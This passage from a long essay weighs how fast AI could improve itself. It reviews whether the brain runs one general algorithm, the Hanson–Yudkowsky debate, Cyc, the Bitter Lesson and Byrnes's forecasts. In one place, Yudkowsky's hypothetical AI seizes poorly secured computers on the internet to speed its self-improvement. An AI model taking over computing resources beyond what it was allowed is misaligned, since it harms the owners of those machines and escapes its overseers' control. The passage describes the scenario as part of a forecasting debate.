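This conclusion doesn't depend on the guesswork about chimpanzees. Their brains are impressive too, and both species may have inherited the most important principles from a common ancestor. But even the entire human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, and the description of the brain's wiring is almost 12 million times longer.

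Learning can't account for the whole gap. To learn 7 × 10^16 bits in twenty years, a person would have to store about 110 million bits every second. Much of the wiring must be repetition, or accidents of growth that make little difference to how anyone thinks. Some of it does come from experience. When experimenters raised kittens surrounded by stripes at one angle, more of the visual cortex came to respond to that angle (Sur 2015, in *Cortical Development*).

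At about 240 bits per line of code, a design of 125 million bits would fill roughly 520,000 lines. That's small enough for a team to understand, but hardly the single insight that a hard takeoff from one discovery requires. It would also be enough for 200 separate mechanisms of 2,600 lines each. The genome estimate rules out a brain whose every connection is innate, but it is consistent with either one general learning algorithm or a few hundred specialized ones.

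The true design could be much shorter. Nielsen suspects that many of the 125 million bits might be fine-tuning. Genes also have to specify how to build neurons out of proteins and keep them alive, which a programmer could ignore. But a genome does nothing without a living cell, and the software might have to include some of what chemistry and a growing body contribute.

Even if we knew the exact length of the program, we couldn't infer how much work it would take to find, since short programs can be very hard to discover. Evolution tried out designs in an immense number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Researchers should need far fewer attempts, since they can reason about what went wrong and examine a working brain. How many fewer depends on what shortcuts they find, which we can't learn by counting base pairs.

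### A society of specialists

Marvin Minsky thought the search for a single principle was misguided. In the 1970s and 1980s he developed a theory called the Society of Mind, in which intelligence comes from many simple and very different processes that he called agents. He cited as support the brain's hundreds of regions and smaller clusters of neurons, many with their own architecture and role in mental life.

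Evolutionary psychologists reached a similar view by asking what brains evolved to do. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby (2015) proposed that any mental program that is clever in one area will be foolish in others. Because brains are tiny compared with the world they deal with, evolution selected compact tricks that each work in one domain, such as reading facial expressions, avoiding contagion or predicting how objects move. Tooby called these programs "idiot savants" and concluded that there was no master algorithm for general intelligence to find.

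A collection like this needs a lot of machinery to determine which program to rely on in a given situation, translate between programs that store information differently, and settle conflicts. Tooby described getting halfway up a cliff in the Sierra and feeling the terror of falling compete with the need to keep moving toward safety. If minds work this way, engineers who discover one of the programs still have to build all the others, plus the machinery that coordinates them.

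A good deal of evidence supports specialisation. Every known culture has music, dance and a taboo on incest between mother and son, and languages everywhere have verbs, pronouns and swear words. Brain functions also tend to be in the same places in different people, so it's natural to suspect that genes determine where they are.

But a uniform learner could produce much of this too. The main pathways into the cortex are in similar places in everyone, so the same areas receive the same kinds of signal and learn the same kinds of thing. Reading shows that a function can have a standard location without having its own innate mechanism. Literate adults use much the same small patch of visual cortex to recognise written words, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, which is too recent for an area to have evolved for it.

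Tooby's law also seems to conflate a finished skill with the method that acquired it. A network that has learned to recognise faces may be useless at grammar, but the procedure that trained it could have trained another network to parse sentences. Tooby wrote that the law had stalled progress toward true AI. Since then, general-purpose models have learned to prove theorems and to translate large programs from one programming language to another, using broadly the same training methods for both. This removes one reason for thinking that the brain couldn't work the same way, though it doesn't prove that it does.

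Jacob Cannell argued the opposite of Tooby in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. A universal learning machine, in Cannell's sense, starts with a rough initial bias about what the world is like, a reward system, and a general procedure for improving itself, and learns everything else. Cannell argued that evolution should favour such a design, since every additional bit of genetic code is a disadvantage and shorter solutions are exponentially easier to find. Doubling the size of a cortical area needn't make its design any longer, because growth can repeat the same pattern over more tissue.

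Cannell argues that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the visual cortex when trained on natural images. Cannell calls this a computational proof of the one-algorithm hypothesis, but it could equally count against it. If many different algorithms learn the same edge detectors, then finding edge detectors in both V1 and the rewired auditory cortex can't establish that the two areas use the same algorithm. The features may reflect the structure of images more than the structure of the learner.

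Cannell's machine has six main subsystems. The cortex does most of the computing, the cerebellum helps with movement, the thalamus routes signals and the hippocampus stores memories. A group of structures including the amygdala assigns value to things. The basal ganglia, which Cannell compares to a computer's central processor, learn to control how the cortical areas work together. Someone who discovered how the cortex learns would still need substitutes for the other five subsystems, although some might be easy to engineer by other means.

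### How uniform the cortex is

The neuron counts that encouraged Mountcastle had a large exception from the beginning. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* gives a usual range of 80 to 120 neurons per cylinder, but about 270 in the primary visual cortex (V1) of primates. It also describes work on monkeys which found that a common type of neuron has relatively small, simple branches in V1, with few contact points for incoming signals. The branches become larger and more elaborate in areas further forward.

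The standard diagram of how neurons in different layers of the cortex connect, known as the canonical microcircuit, also comes from V1. *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* (Beul and Hilgetag, 2015) argues that this was an unfortunate choice, because V1 is perhaps the most extreme area of all, with very densely packed cells and sharply separated layers. Most areas have fewer cells and less distinct layers. Beul and Hilgetag consider it unlikely that areas this different all share the same internal wiring.

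Detailed reconstructions of small volumes of mouse cortex offer some support for the view that the cortex repeats one basic circuit. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* finds so many similarities between the circuits of different areas that it calls the support for a repeated microcircuit enormous, though it acknowledges differences. A common plan with local variations would fit both these reconstructions and the evidence from monkeys.

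Even people who favour a common circuit limit how far they apply the idea. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* covers only sensory cortex, because there is meaningful evidence that frontal cortex computes differently. Within sensory cortex, it proposes that each layer has the same role in every area but is thicker where it has more work to do. The theory does not resolve some differences in how the activity of neighbouring neurons varies together.

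Planning and deliberate reasoning, which rely heavily on frontal cortex, are closer than edge detection to what people mean by general intelligence, and an AI would use them to improve itself. So the evidence for a common algorithm is best in sensory areas, which matter least to a hard takeoff.

Evidence from development is also mixed. Genes mark out the broad areas of the cortex before fibres from the thalamus arrive, but the tissue can still change its identity for a short time. When experimenters moved very young visual cortex into the touch area of a rat's brain, it formed the clusters of cells that normally process signals from the whiskers, according to Sur. In other transplants, tissue from the back of the cortex grew connections suited to its new location if it was moved on the twelfth day after conception, but by the fourteenth day it grew the connections of its original location.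 These experiments show that cortical areas start out flexible and that their identity soon becomes fixed. They don't settle whether the areas then learn by different rules.

Recent work has found more variety among individual neurons and synapses, the junctions between neurons. *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions* divides one broad class of human cortical neuron into several types with different connections and synaptic behaviour. The same types and patterns appeared in different people, so they are unlikely to be accidents. Some synapses differed more than these types could explain.

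Research on how synapses change with experience most directly challenges the idea of a single learning rule. *The diversity of the plasticitome*, an editorial introducing a recent collection of such studies, concludes that no universal mechanism governs these changes. Different synapses and circuits have their own learning rules, suited to what they compute. The editorial calls for an atlas of these rules across brain regions, cell types and stages of life, which nobody has yet made.

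If this is right, the literal claim that one rule runs throughout the cortex is false. A weaker version could still be true if every area used the same set of rules, say twelve, each at its own type of synapse. Engineers who worked out the combination once could then use it everywhere, but they would have to discover twelve rules instead of one, and perhaps a long list of settings that make the rules work together. The atlas would help to show whether frontal and visual cortex really use the same mixture.

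Some researchers have begun to look for the common design in AI. *The neuroscience of transformers* compares the circuit of a cortical column to one block of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs. A transformer is a stack of blocks that start with the same design and diverge during training, which shows that uniform parts can specialise. The comparison with the cortex is still speculative. The paper itself calls for a model with realistic neurons, but such a model would be informative only if it predicted details of brain activity better than a generic network.

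### Learning from scratch, with innate steering

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the brain could contain a powerful general learner without the whole brain being one. He works on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI that learns by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up most of the brain's volume. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for functions such as hunger, pain, fear and some social drives.

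Learning from scratch means that a region starts life without useful knowledge, like a neural network before training. The region can still be complex and have innate structure, because genes can determine its layers, its connections to other regions and its learning rules, all of which can vary between regions. The differences between cortical areas therefore count against Mountcastle's proposal much more than against Byrnes's. Refuting Byrnes would require evidence that the cortex begins with specific knowledge, such as a working grammar or a detector for snakes.

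The steering part explains how people can share so many behaviours without inheriting a program for each. A crude circuit in the brainstem might turn a newborn's eyes toward anything that looks roughly like a face. The cortex then receives many images of faces and learns to recognise them in detail. Tooby's experience on the cliff would also fit, with innate circuits supplying the fear and the cortex working out a route to safety. Both sides of the old argument would be partly right, because people would have many specialised drives but get their knowledge from general learning.

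Someone trying to build AGI needs to know how much of the steering part is necessary. An AI has no use for hunger, and it could probably prove theorems without wanting company. Human social drives matter more for what an AI would want than for what it could do. Other signals, such as curiosity, may be harder to leave out. A child without curiosity would practise and learn less, however good the cortex's learning rule. If a few simple rewards are enough to keep a general learner exploring, most of the remaining difficulty lies in the learning algorithm. If the learner needs hundreds of well-tuned signals at the right stages of growth, engineers who found the cortex's algorithm would still have to design much of the steering part.

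## Better design or more knowledge: the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate

The brain is evidence that a fairly compact design can produce general intelligence, but we can't infer from it how many discoveries engineers would need to match it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in late 2008, and again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the second debate, Hanson (2011) reduced the disagreement to one question: how "chunky and powerful" are the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general?

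Suppose there are many such insights, and that a mind can use one only if someone rebuilds the mind around it. Humans can't rebuild their own minds. Now suppose an AI team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI that uses it. This AI finds the next insight sooner than all the other teams put together, rebuilds itself, and repeats the process. It starts out knowing almost nothing, but it becomes so good at learning that a few weeks later it knows more than the rest of the world combined.

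If each insight is small, an AI gains only a slight edge from it. Other teams make their own discoveries in the meantime, and everyone improves together. Hanson left out the advantages that any AI would have over a brain, such as code it can edit, because every competing team's AI would have them too.

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. Hanson expected superintelligence to depend far more on huge amounts of content and computing power.

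### How progress could jump

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts describe several ways in which steady effort could lead to sudden gains. In a cascade, one development makes the next possible. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of farming. Farmers stay in one place and trade repeatedly, so they need records of debts, and the records lead to writing. Their surpluses also support cities, where some people can spend their whole lives on one subject. Progress sped up enormously, though people had not taken up farming in order to develop writing or professional specialists.

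A cycle is a process whose output feeds into its next round. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of further splits each split causes is called k. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

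A small difference in k has a large effect over many rounds. If two reactions each start with 1,000 splits, one with a k of 0.9994 and the other with a k of 1.0006, then after 10,000 rounds the first is down to two or three splits per round and the second is up to about 400,000.

Fermi's pile also shows that crossing a threshold needn't lead to a fast explosion. Because k was only just above 1, the reaction took two minutes to double. The physicists followed it on a chart recorder, and Fermi stopped it after 28 minutes. An AI whose improvements each led to slightly more than one further improvement might also accelerate gradually enough for people to intervene. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the analogy is inexact, because every round of fission is alike, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

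An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, makes a whole range of problems easier. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until they can do almost every sum they encounter. Someone who understands addition can do all of those sums and any others. Yudkowsky expected AI programmers with insights into intelligence to suddenly get ahead of programmers without them.

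Recursive self-improvement can produce sudden gains too, but it often achieves little. Yudkowsky considered an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it makes itself 20% faster, it has time to find a few more improvements. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, but never exceeds 25%, because each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before.

More hardware could push a process like this over the threshold. Yudkowsky described an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified. It then rents far more computers, or takes over poorly secured ones on the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement also has a greater effect, because it runs on all the extra hardware.

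Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to either stall or explode, based on two historical trends. Evolution put roughly constant selection pressure on brains, and they improved at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Human brains then stayed much the same while people accumulated knowledge and technology, which grew exponentially or faster. If these discoveries start to improve the brain that makes them, growth should become faster still, unless diminishing returns cancel out the feedback.

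Suppose an AI makes 100 improvements in its first round, and each one leads to k more in the next. If k is 0.5, the AI makes 200 improvements in total and stops. If k is 1.5, it makes about 330,000 in round 21 alone. The number per round stays fairly steady only when k is very close to 1.

This makes a steady pace look like a coincidence, but it leaves out how long each round takes. If a round takes ten years, even a k of 1.5 gives a soft takeoff. The world economy has reinvested its output for centuries and grows by a few percent a year. Yudkowsky put no numbers on these quantities, so it is hard to say how unlikely a soft takeoff is.

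### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence that better brain designs can bring large gains was human evolution. By his figures, humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. These differences are modest compared with the gap in what the two species have achieved, which includes human travel to the Moon.

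If brain design had hit steeply diminishing returns, the last steps toward human intelligence should have taken evolution much longer than the earlier ones, or required vastly more genes or brain tissue. Yudkowsky saw no sign of this and concluded that brain design had not hit diminishing returns by the human level. He compared the growth of our ancestors' brains, which took about five million years to grow fivefold, with a successful AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

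He called the evolutionary evidence only a light suggestion of a critical threshold. A few million years is long enough for many adaptations, so humans may have pulled ahead through a cascade in which each adaptation led to the next. In one sequence he proposed, our ancestors got better at understanding each other, which helped them understand themselves, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit their rivals. If that is what happened, human intelligence depends on many improvements, and the comparison with chimpanzees is poor evidence for a single core algorithm.

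Hanson thought the key human advantage was culture. Chimpanzees learn from each other too, but not enough for knowledge to build up. Humans could pass on knowledge more precisely because they had language, and could use more of it because they had free hands and roamed more widely. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones after that.

If 1,000 people know a useful trick and each passes it on to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation, about five people will know it after fifty generations. If the average is 1.1, about 117,000 will. A small improvement in teaching could turn a species that forgets its discoveries into one that accumulates them. This is the same kind of threshold as in Fermi's pile, but it applies to a population, and no individual needs a radically better brain.

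Yudkowsky answered that culture depends on architecture. In the book of his debate with Hanson, he pointed out that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. At Jane Street, he said that a species without the right architecture can't really compete. Hanson replied that if you improved some people's brains and left them isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much accumulated content.

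These claims are compatible. A mind may need a certain architecture before it can use culture, and after that its success may depend mostly on how much culture it gets. Hanson's explanation doesn't rule out a jump in AI. Our ancestors had to build their culture over many thousands of years, but an AI that crossed the threshold would already have a civilisation's worth of writing to learn from.

### Signs of missing insights

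Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky six reasons for thinking that powerful insights remain undiscovered. One was human dominance over chimpanzees. Another was that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, which might mean that clever people share some feature of brain design that improves everything.

Hanson offered three other explanations for the correlation, none of which requires a difference in architecture. People who are good at one thing may tend to marry people who are good at another, so their children inherit both talents. Different abilities may make each other more useful. Or the whole brain may depend on some chemical resource that varies from person to person.

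Yudkowsky also cited the many specific ways human reasoning goes wrong, which a better design might avoid. Hanson answered that every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it isn't clear people's biases do them much harm in typical real decisions. As computing gets cheaper, future minds will be able to use more of it to become more reliable, which wouldn't require a new idea about how to think.

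Chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that they lack something important in their architecture. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't do the most demanding jobs either, and that we have no reason to think they lack some special architecture. He thought that chimpanzees were intelligent enough for society's simplest jobs but that, like most animals, they refuse to take orders. This is probably his weakest reply, because disobedience might keep chimpanzees from doing simple jobs but doesn't explain why nobody can teach them chemistry.

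Yudkowsky saw the invention of science as a single insight that led to progress in many fields. Hanson thought people had probably tried similar things many times before, but with too few participants or too little communication between them. On this view, science needed a large enough community but no change to anyone's brain. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) also emphasise the group in *What Makes Us Smart*, describing scientific institutions as a way for cultural evolution to turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Still, a method that only works in a large community can be very powerful, and a large community of AIs might be quick to assemble.

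Yudkowsky's last reason was that researchers working specifically on AGI focused on architecture and shared little content. Hanson noted that they were a small group and the vast majority of AI researchers spent their time collecting and implementing small insights. Academia also discouraged large shared projects, because it is hard to publish a small change to a big system. What researchers chose to work on is weak evidence for either side.

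### Hanson's case for small steps

Besides explaining away Yudkowsky's evidence, Hanson had his own reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare. The most general came from the economics of innovation. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so an insight that greatly improved all of it would be an extreme exception.

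Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have seen modern software.

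Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. Humans still had to do most of the work, so each improvement led to less than one further improvement. He wrote that if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, we might have had "a situation on our hands". The distinction is fair, because Engelbart's experience is evidence about tools that help a human designer a little, and much weaker evidence about an AI that does the designing.

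Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010) compares minds with cities. By one estimate, the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city is organised. Nobody understands in any depth why that organisation works so well, and the parts of a city depend on each other in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign it from scratch. Hanson expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

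The comparison is less convincing if the designer of a mind doesn't have to work out the details. Unlike city planners, who have to decide where the roads go, parents don't decide how their child's neurons connect. If a short, general learning method can organise a mind through experience, the finished mind may still be as intricate as New York.

Hanson also looked at the largest changes in human history. In his account, whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, rather than immediately making it larger. The same was true of the farming and industrial revolutions. He inferred that all three changes came from better ways to spread innovations, so any gains from brain architecture must have helped mainly with spreading them. However, three cases are not many, and none involved a mind that could rewrite itself.

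His other evidence came from AI, where older researchers told him that "new" architectures were almost always rearrangements of old ones. This doesn't prove much, since a rearrangement can work far better than the original. Hanson's point about hardware was stronger. He observed that most successes in AI came when computers got cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He also noted that recent successes, such as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, combined many small contributions.

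Even if Hanson was right about all of this, one team could still get far ahead. A reader of *Debating Yudkowsky* pointed out that an AI doing research might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights a week as the best human. Those insights could add up to a very large lead even if each were small.

### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson's remaining argument came from Douglas Lenat, the creator of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the 1980s that Yudkowsky admired. EURISKO started with the rule "investigate extreme cases", for example, and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without ever having played a human. Lenat helped by removing bad rules, but couldn't keep the program from stalling.

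Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stalled because it had no insight into what it was doing, and so made its changes blindly or by following simple procedures. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough. The more you know, the faster you can learn, so he wanted to give a computer enough common knowledge to read and ask questions for itself.

That project was Cyc, whose staff wrote facts about the world as logical statements. One statement, for example, linked "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as". A program drew conclusions by chaining the statements together. The company behind Cyc reports that Cyc has about 25 million of them. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes Lenat's forty years of work on Cyc as an attempt to capture the world in much the same logic that Aristotle and Leibniz used.

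In 2008 Hanson found the size and scope of Cyc's database "truly spectacular". He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky thought almost all of it was "fake knowledge", and proposed testing a program by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but he thought nothing in it would count as knowledge of the real world.

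Hanson objected that people would fail this test as well. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a new random symbol, you couldn't have a conversation.

LLMs are relevant to this exchange because they start training with no information about what their symbols mean. They receive text as arbitrary numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and they learn to use these numbers by predicting an enormous amount of text. Symbols without built-in meanings can therefore be enough to learn from, but the learner must be powerful and needs far more text than Lenat's team could ever have written.

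### How the predictions fared

In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. Machine learning outperformed it at almost everything, and the leading AI systems did not need its database. Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011, suggesting that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind. Wolfram, who called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", never managed to use it.

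Hanson was right about computing power, while Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter most. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network often credited with starting the deep learning boom, ran on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network than before in about a week. From then until 2020, the computation used in training runs doubled about every six months, an increase of about 65,000 times over eight years.

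Yudkowsky later blamed AI's reliance on hardware on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not on anything fundamental about computer science. He may be right that a much better algorithm exists. But anyone who believed his 2008 view would have been very surprised by how much computing power AI went on to use.

The failure of Cyc and the importance of computing power both fit a pattern that AI researcher Richard Sutton described in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* explains, Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their systems, and that methods that make better use of growing computing power keep beating those systems. In chess, for example, programs that relied on fast search beat programs that relied on expert knowledge. This pattern counts against Lenat's approach, but it doesn't favour Yudkowsky's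 either, because Sutton credits much of the progress to hardware.

Each side has a good example to support its view of how important human content is. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that discarding centuries of human expertise had made it play better. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools. Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, so a program can create all the experience it needs. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game with hidden information, needed human games to get started.

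General-purpose systems depend much more on human content. GPT-4 and similar models learned from a large part of everything people have written. The paper on PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model, credits 18 people with work on data, more than it credits with work on architecture. So Lenat was right that an AI needs a vast amount of knowledge, but wrong to think people would have to enter it by hand. Yudkowsky was right to put learning first, though he hadn't expected the learner to need so much human writing.

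The two men also disagreed about how easily AI projects could share their progress. Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to prevent sharing, whereas Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. Most of the field has since adopted neural networks, and largely a single type, the transformer. When one project improves transformers, others can use the improvement for language, speech and images, which makes it harder for any one project to get far ahead.

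It is less clear who was right about AIs sharing what they have learned. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson here too, partly because averaging the internal numbers of two related image generators can produce a model that combines them sensibly. Commenters disagreed, saying that language models can't exchange knowledge this way, although one can train on another's output, and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch.

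Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. Hanson expected progress to come from a great many small improvements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which is much closer to what Hanson expected.

Yudkowsky did better on generality. A fairly simple network can learn to write, program and translate, and he later said he had argued for something like this against Hanson. The 2023 comparison found no clear prediction of it in the debate. He had said human-level AI would be able to work in many fields, but that isn't the same as saying a simple design would be enough.

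In 2021 Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued" in the debate. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. It also counts against his timing, because he had expected broad ability to depend on deep insights that researchers turned out not to need.

According to the comparison, Hanson did slightly better overall, but a draw or a clear win for him would also be a reasonable verdict. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on general architectures and on how soon powerful AI would arrive, and that Hanson had an equally obvious one on computing power, huge investments and selling AI to the world. The result depends a good deal on which predictions you count, and many of them were vague.

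The comparison also stops in 2023. The same commenter described the leading systems of the time as relying on imitation of human experts and mostly not producing new knowledge. General-purpose models now prove new mathematical theorems, so that description is no longer true. More importantly, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* Yudkowsky expected a decisive break when AIs could do AI theory themselves. The systems of 2008 to 2023 couldn't do that at the level of human researchers, so their record is good evidence about how AI gets to that point but much weaker evidence about how fast it would improve afterwards.

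## Whether the core algorithm is still undiscovered

The argument for a hard takeoff from a single algorithm assumes that nobody has found the algorithm yet. Few people would have disputed this assumption in 2008. But in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance now think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If they are right, researchers already have the basic method. Byrnes instead expects LLMs to fall short and a simpler, far more powerful algorithm to overtake them suddenly.

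### Scaling as the general recipe

The majority view fits Sutton's bitter lesson, that methods that use growing computing power keep beating methods that build in human expertise. Sutton gave other examples besides chess. In the 1970s, some speech recognition researchers built systems using what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and these systems lost to statistical methods that did more computation. In computer vision, engineers designed detectors for edges and other features by hand until neural networks learned better ones from examples. Sutton thought search and learning were the methods that would keep improving as computers got faster.

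LLMs continued the pattern. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining has grown much less since. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it. Developers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

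The result can do a great deal. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's LLM, Claude, wrote the first complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, in 11 days of largely autonomous work. People had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a community effort begun in 2024 to put the proof into Lean was still unfinished.

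Someone who believes the known recipe is enough can point out that getting from GPT-1 to today's models required no new theory of intelligence, but the recipe did change. Reinforcement learning became a major part of it only after gains from pretraining alone had slowed, so "more of the same" describes 2018 to 2023 better than the years since.

### Byrnes's argument for a missing algorithm

Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI, based on what people can do. They can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without outside help to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. LLMs in 2025 needed that help from humans. Byrnes believes they always will, whatever developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for this.

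Byrnes argues that a better algorithm exists, and he cites the human cortex as proof. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and has about 100 million repeating units. The evidence for that uniformity is mixed, especially outside the sensory areas, but Byrnes thinks the argument also works for the whole brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome. People invented farming, science and rockets using that one design, without modification. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that sees, talks and founds companies. Nobody has, so he concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

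This shows that nobody fully understands the cortex, but it doesn't show that the cortex has a much better algorithm than the ones in use. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several rivals to the transformer, such as RWKV and Mamba, perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But developers train all these networks in much the same way on much the same text, so the networks may share a limit that a really different method would not have.

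Byrnes next argues that a brain-like AGI would need no special development for each new job. A person who wants to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot just tries it, and gets much better within a few hours. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to do the same. He expects people who think in terms of LLMs to propose preparing an AI to run a restaurant by collecting emails and files from successful owners, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, but no human owner learned the trade that way.

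Byrnes also expects it to need very little hardware. He guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that developers could train and run an AGI of human ability and speed on something like one consumer gaming graphics card. He estimates that training would take at most a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. Ten data-centre chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, would finish in about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he expects. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that, and governments could not find them by looking for giant data centres.

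Byrnes expects superintelligence to take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that bears on AGI. This is his most important claim about takeoff speed, because a team of fifteen would need at most two years to do that work. The scenario forecast AI 2027 allows millions of person-years for the same work. Byrnes doesn't say that getting to the first impressive result will be easy. In 2025 he guessed that the new approach would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, and he thought it would look like an obscure research topic until shortly before superintelligence.

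He expects the climb to take between zero and two years of calendar time. At the low end, a system could go from irrelevant to superintelligent within a week, in a single training run. Two years would be too long to count as a hard takeoff, but it would still give governments little time. The new superintelligence wouldn't know everything at first. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it might be unable to answer a question about it, but after a day of study it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

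None of this requires the AI to improve itself. In Bostrom's terms, people who expect LLMs to produce a fast takeoff usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that the effort going into AI research will rise even faster as AIs contribute to it. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low across the whole range that matters, so a few human researchers would be enough to produce a fast takeoff. AIs that were good at AI research would speed up the last part of that progress, but he thinks they would already be good at nearly everything else by then.

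### AlphaZero and the imitation of human text

Byrnes expects such a short climb by analogy with AlphaZero, which succeeded DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and taught itself chess as well as Go. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more than extra training to get it from there to far above every human, because the method doesn't depend on human knowledge.

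LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which made them useful early, but Byrnes expects it to limit them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like AGI would start more slowly because it would have to work out what things mean instead of reproducing what people say about them. A person who doesn't understand a remark asks what it means, while an LLM in pretraining learns to make the same remark in the same situation. Byrnes also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having learned a grammatical language from anyone. An LLM trained on text with no grammar would not start producing grammar. A commenter replied that groups of neural networks have invented simple languages when they had to cooperate in a simulated world, so this may be a limit of training on text and not of neural networks.

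If the analogy holds, researchers would have to overcome nearly every obstacle to brain-like AGI before it could do any intellectual work that LLMs can't. Few obstacles would then remain before superintelligence.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, drew a different lesson from the same games. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and even AlphaZero needed a good deal more computation to do it. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero's play by two to four standard deviations of human playing strength, so going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much. He expects AIs that match top humans in general ability to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard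 deviations would take about 38,000 times as much computation.

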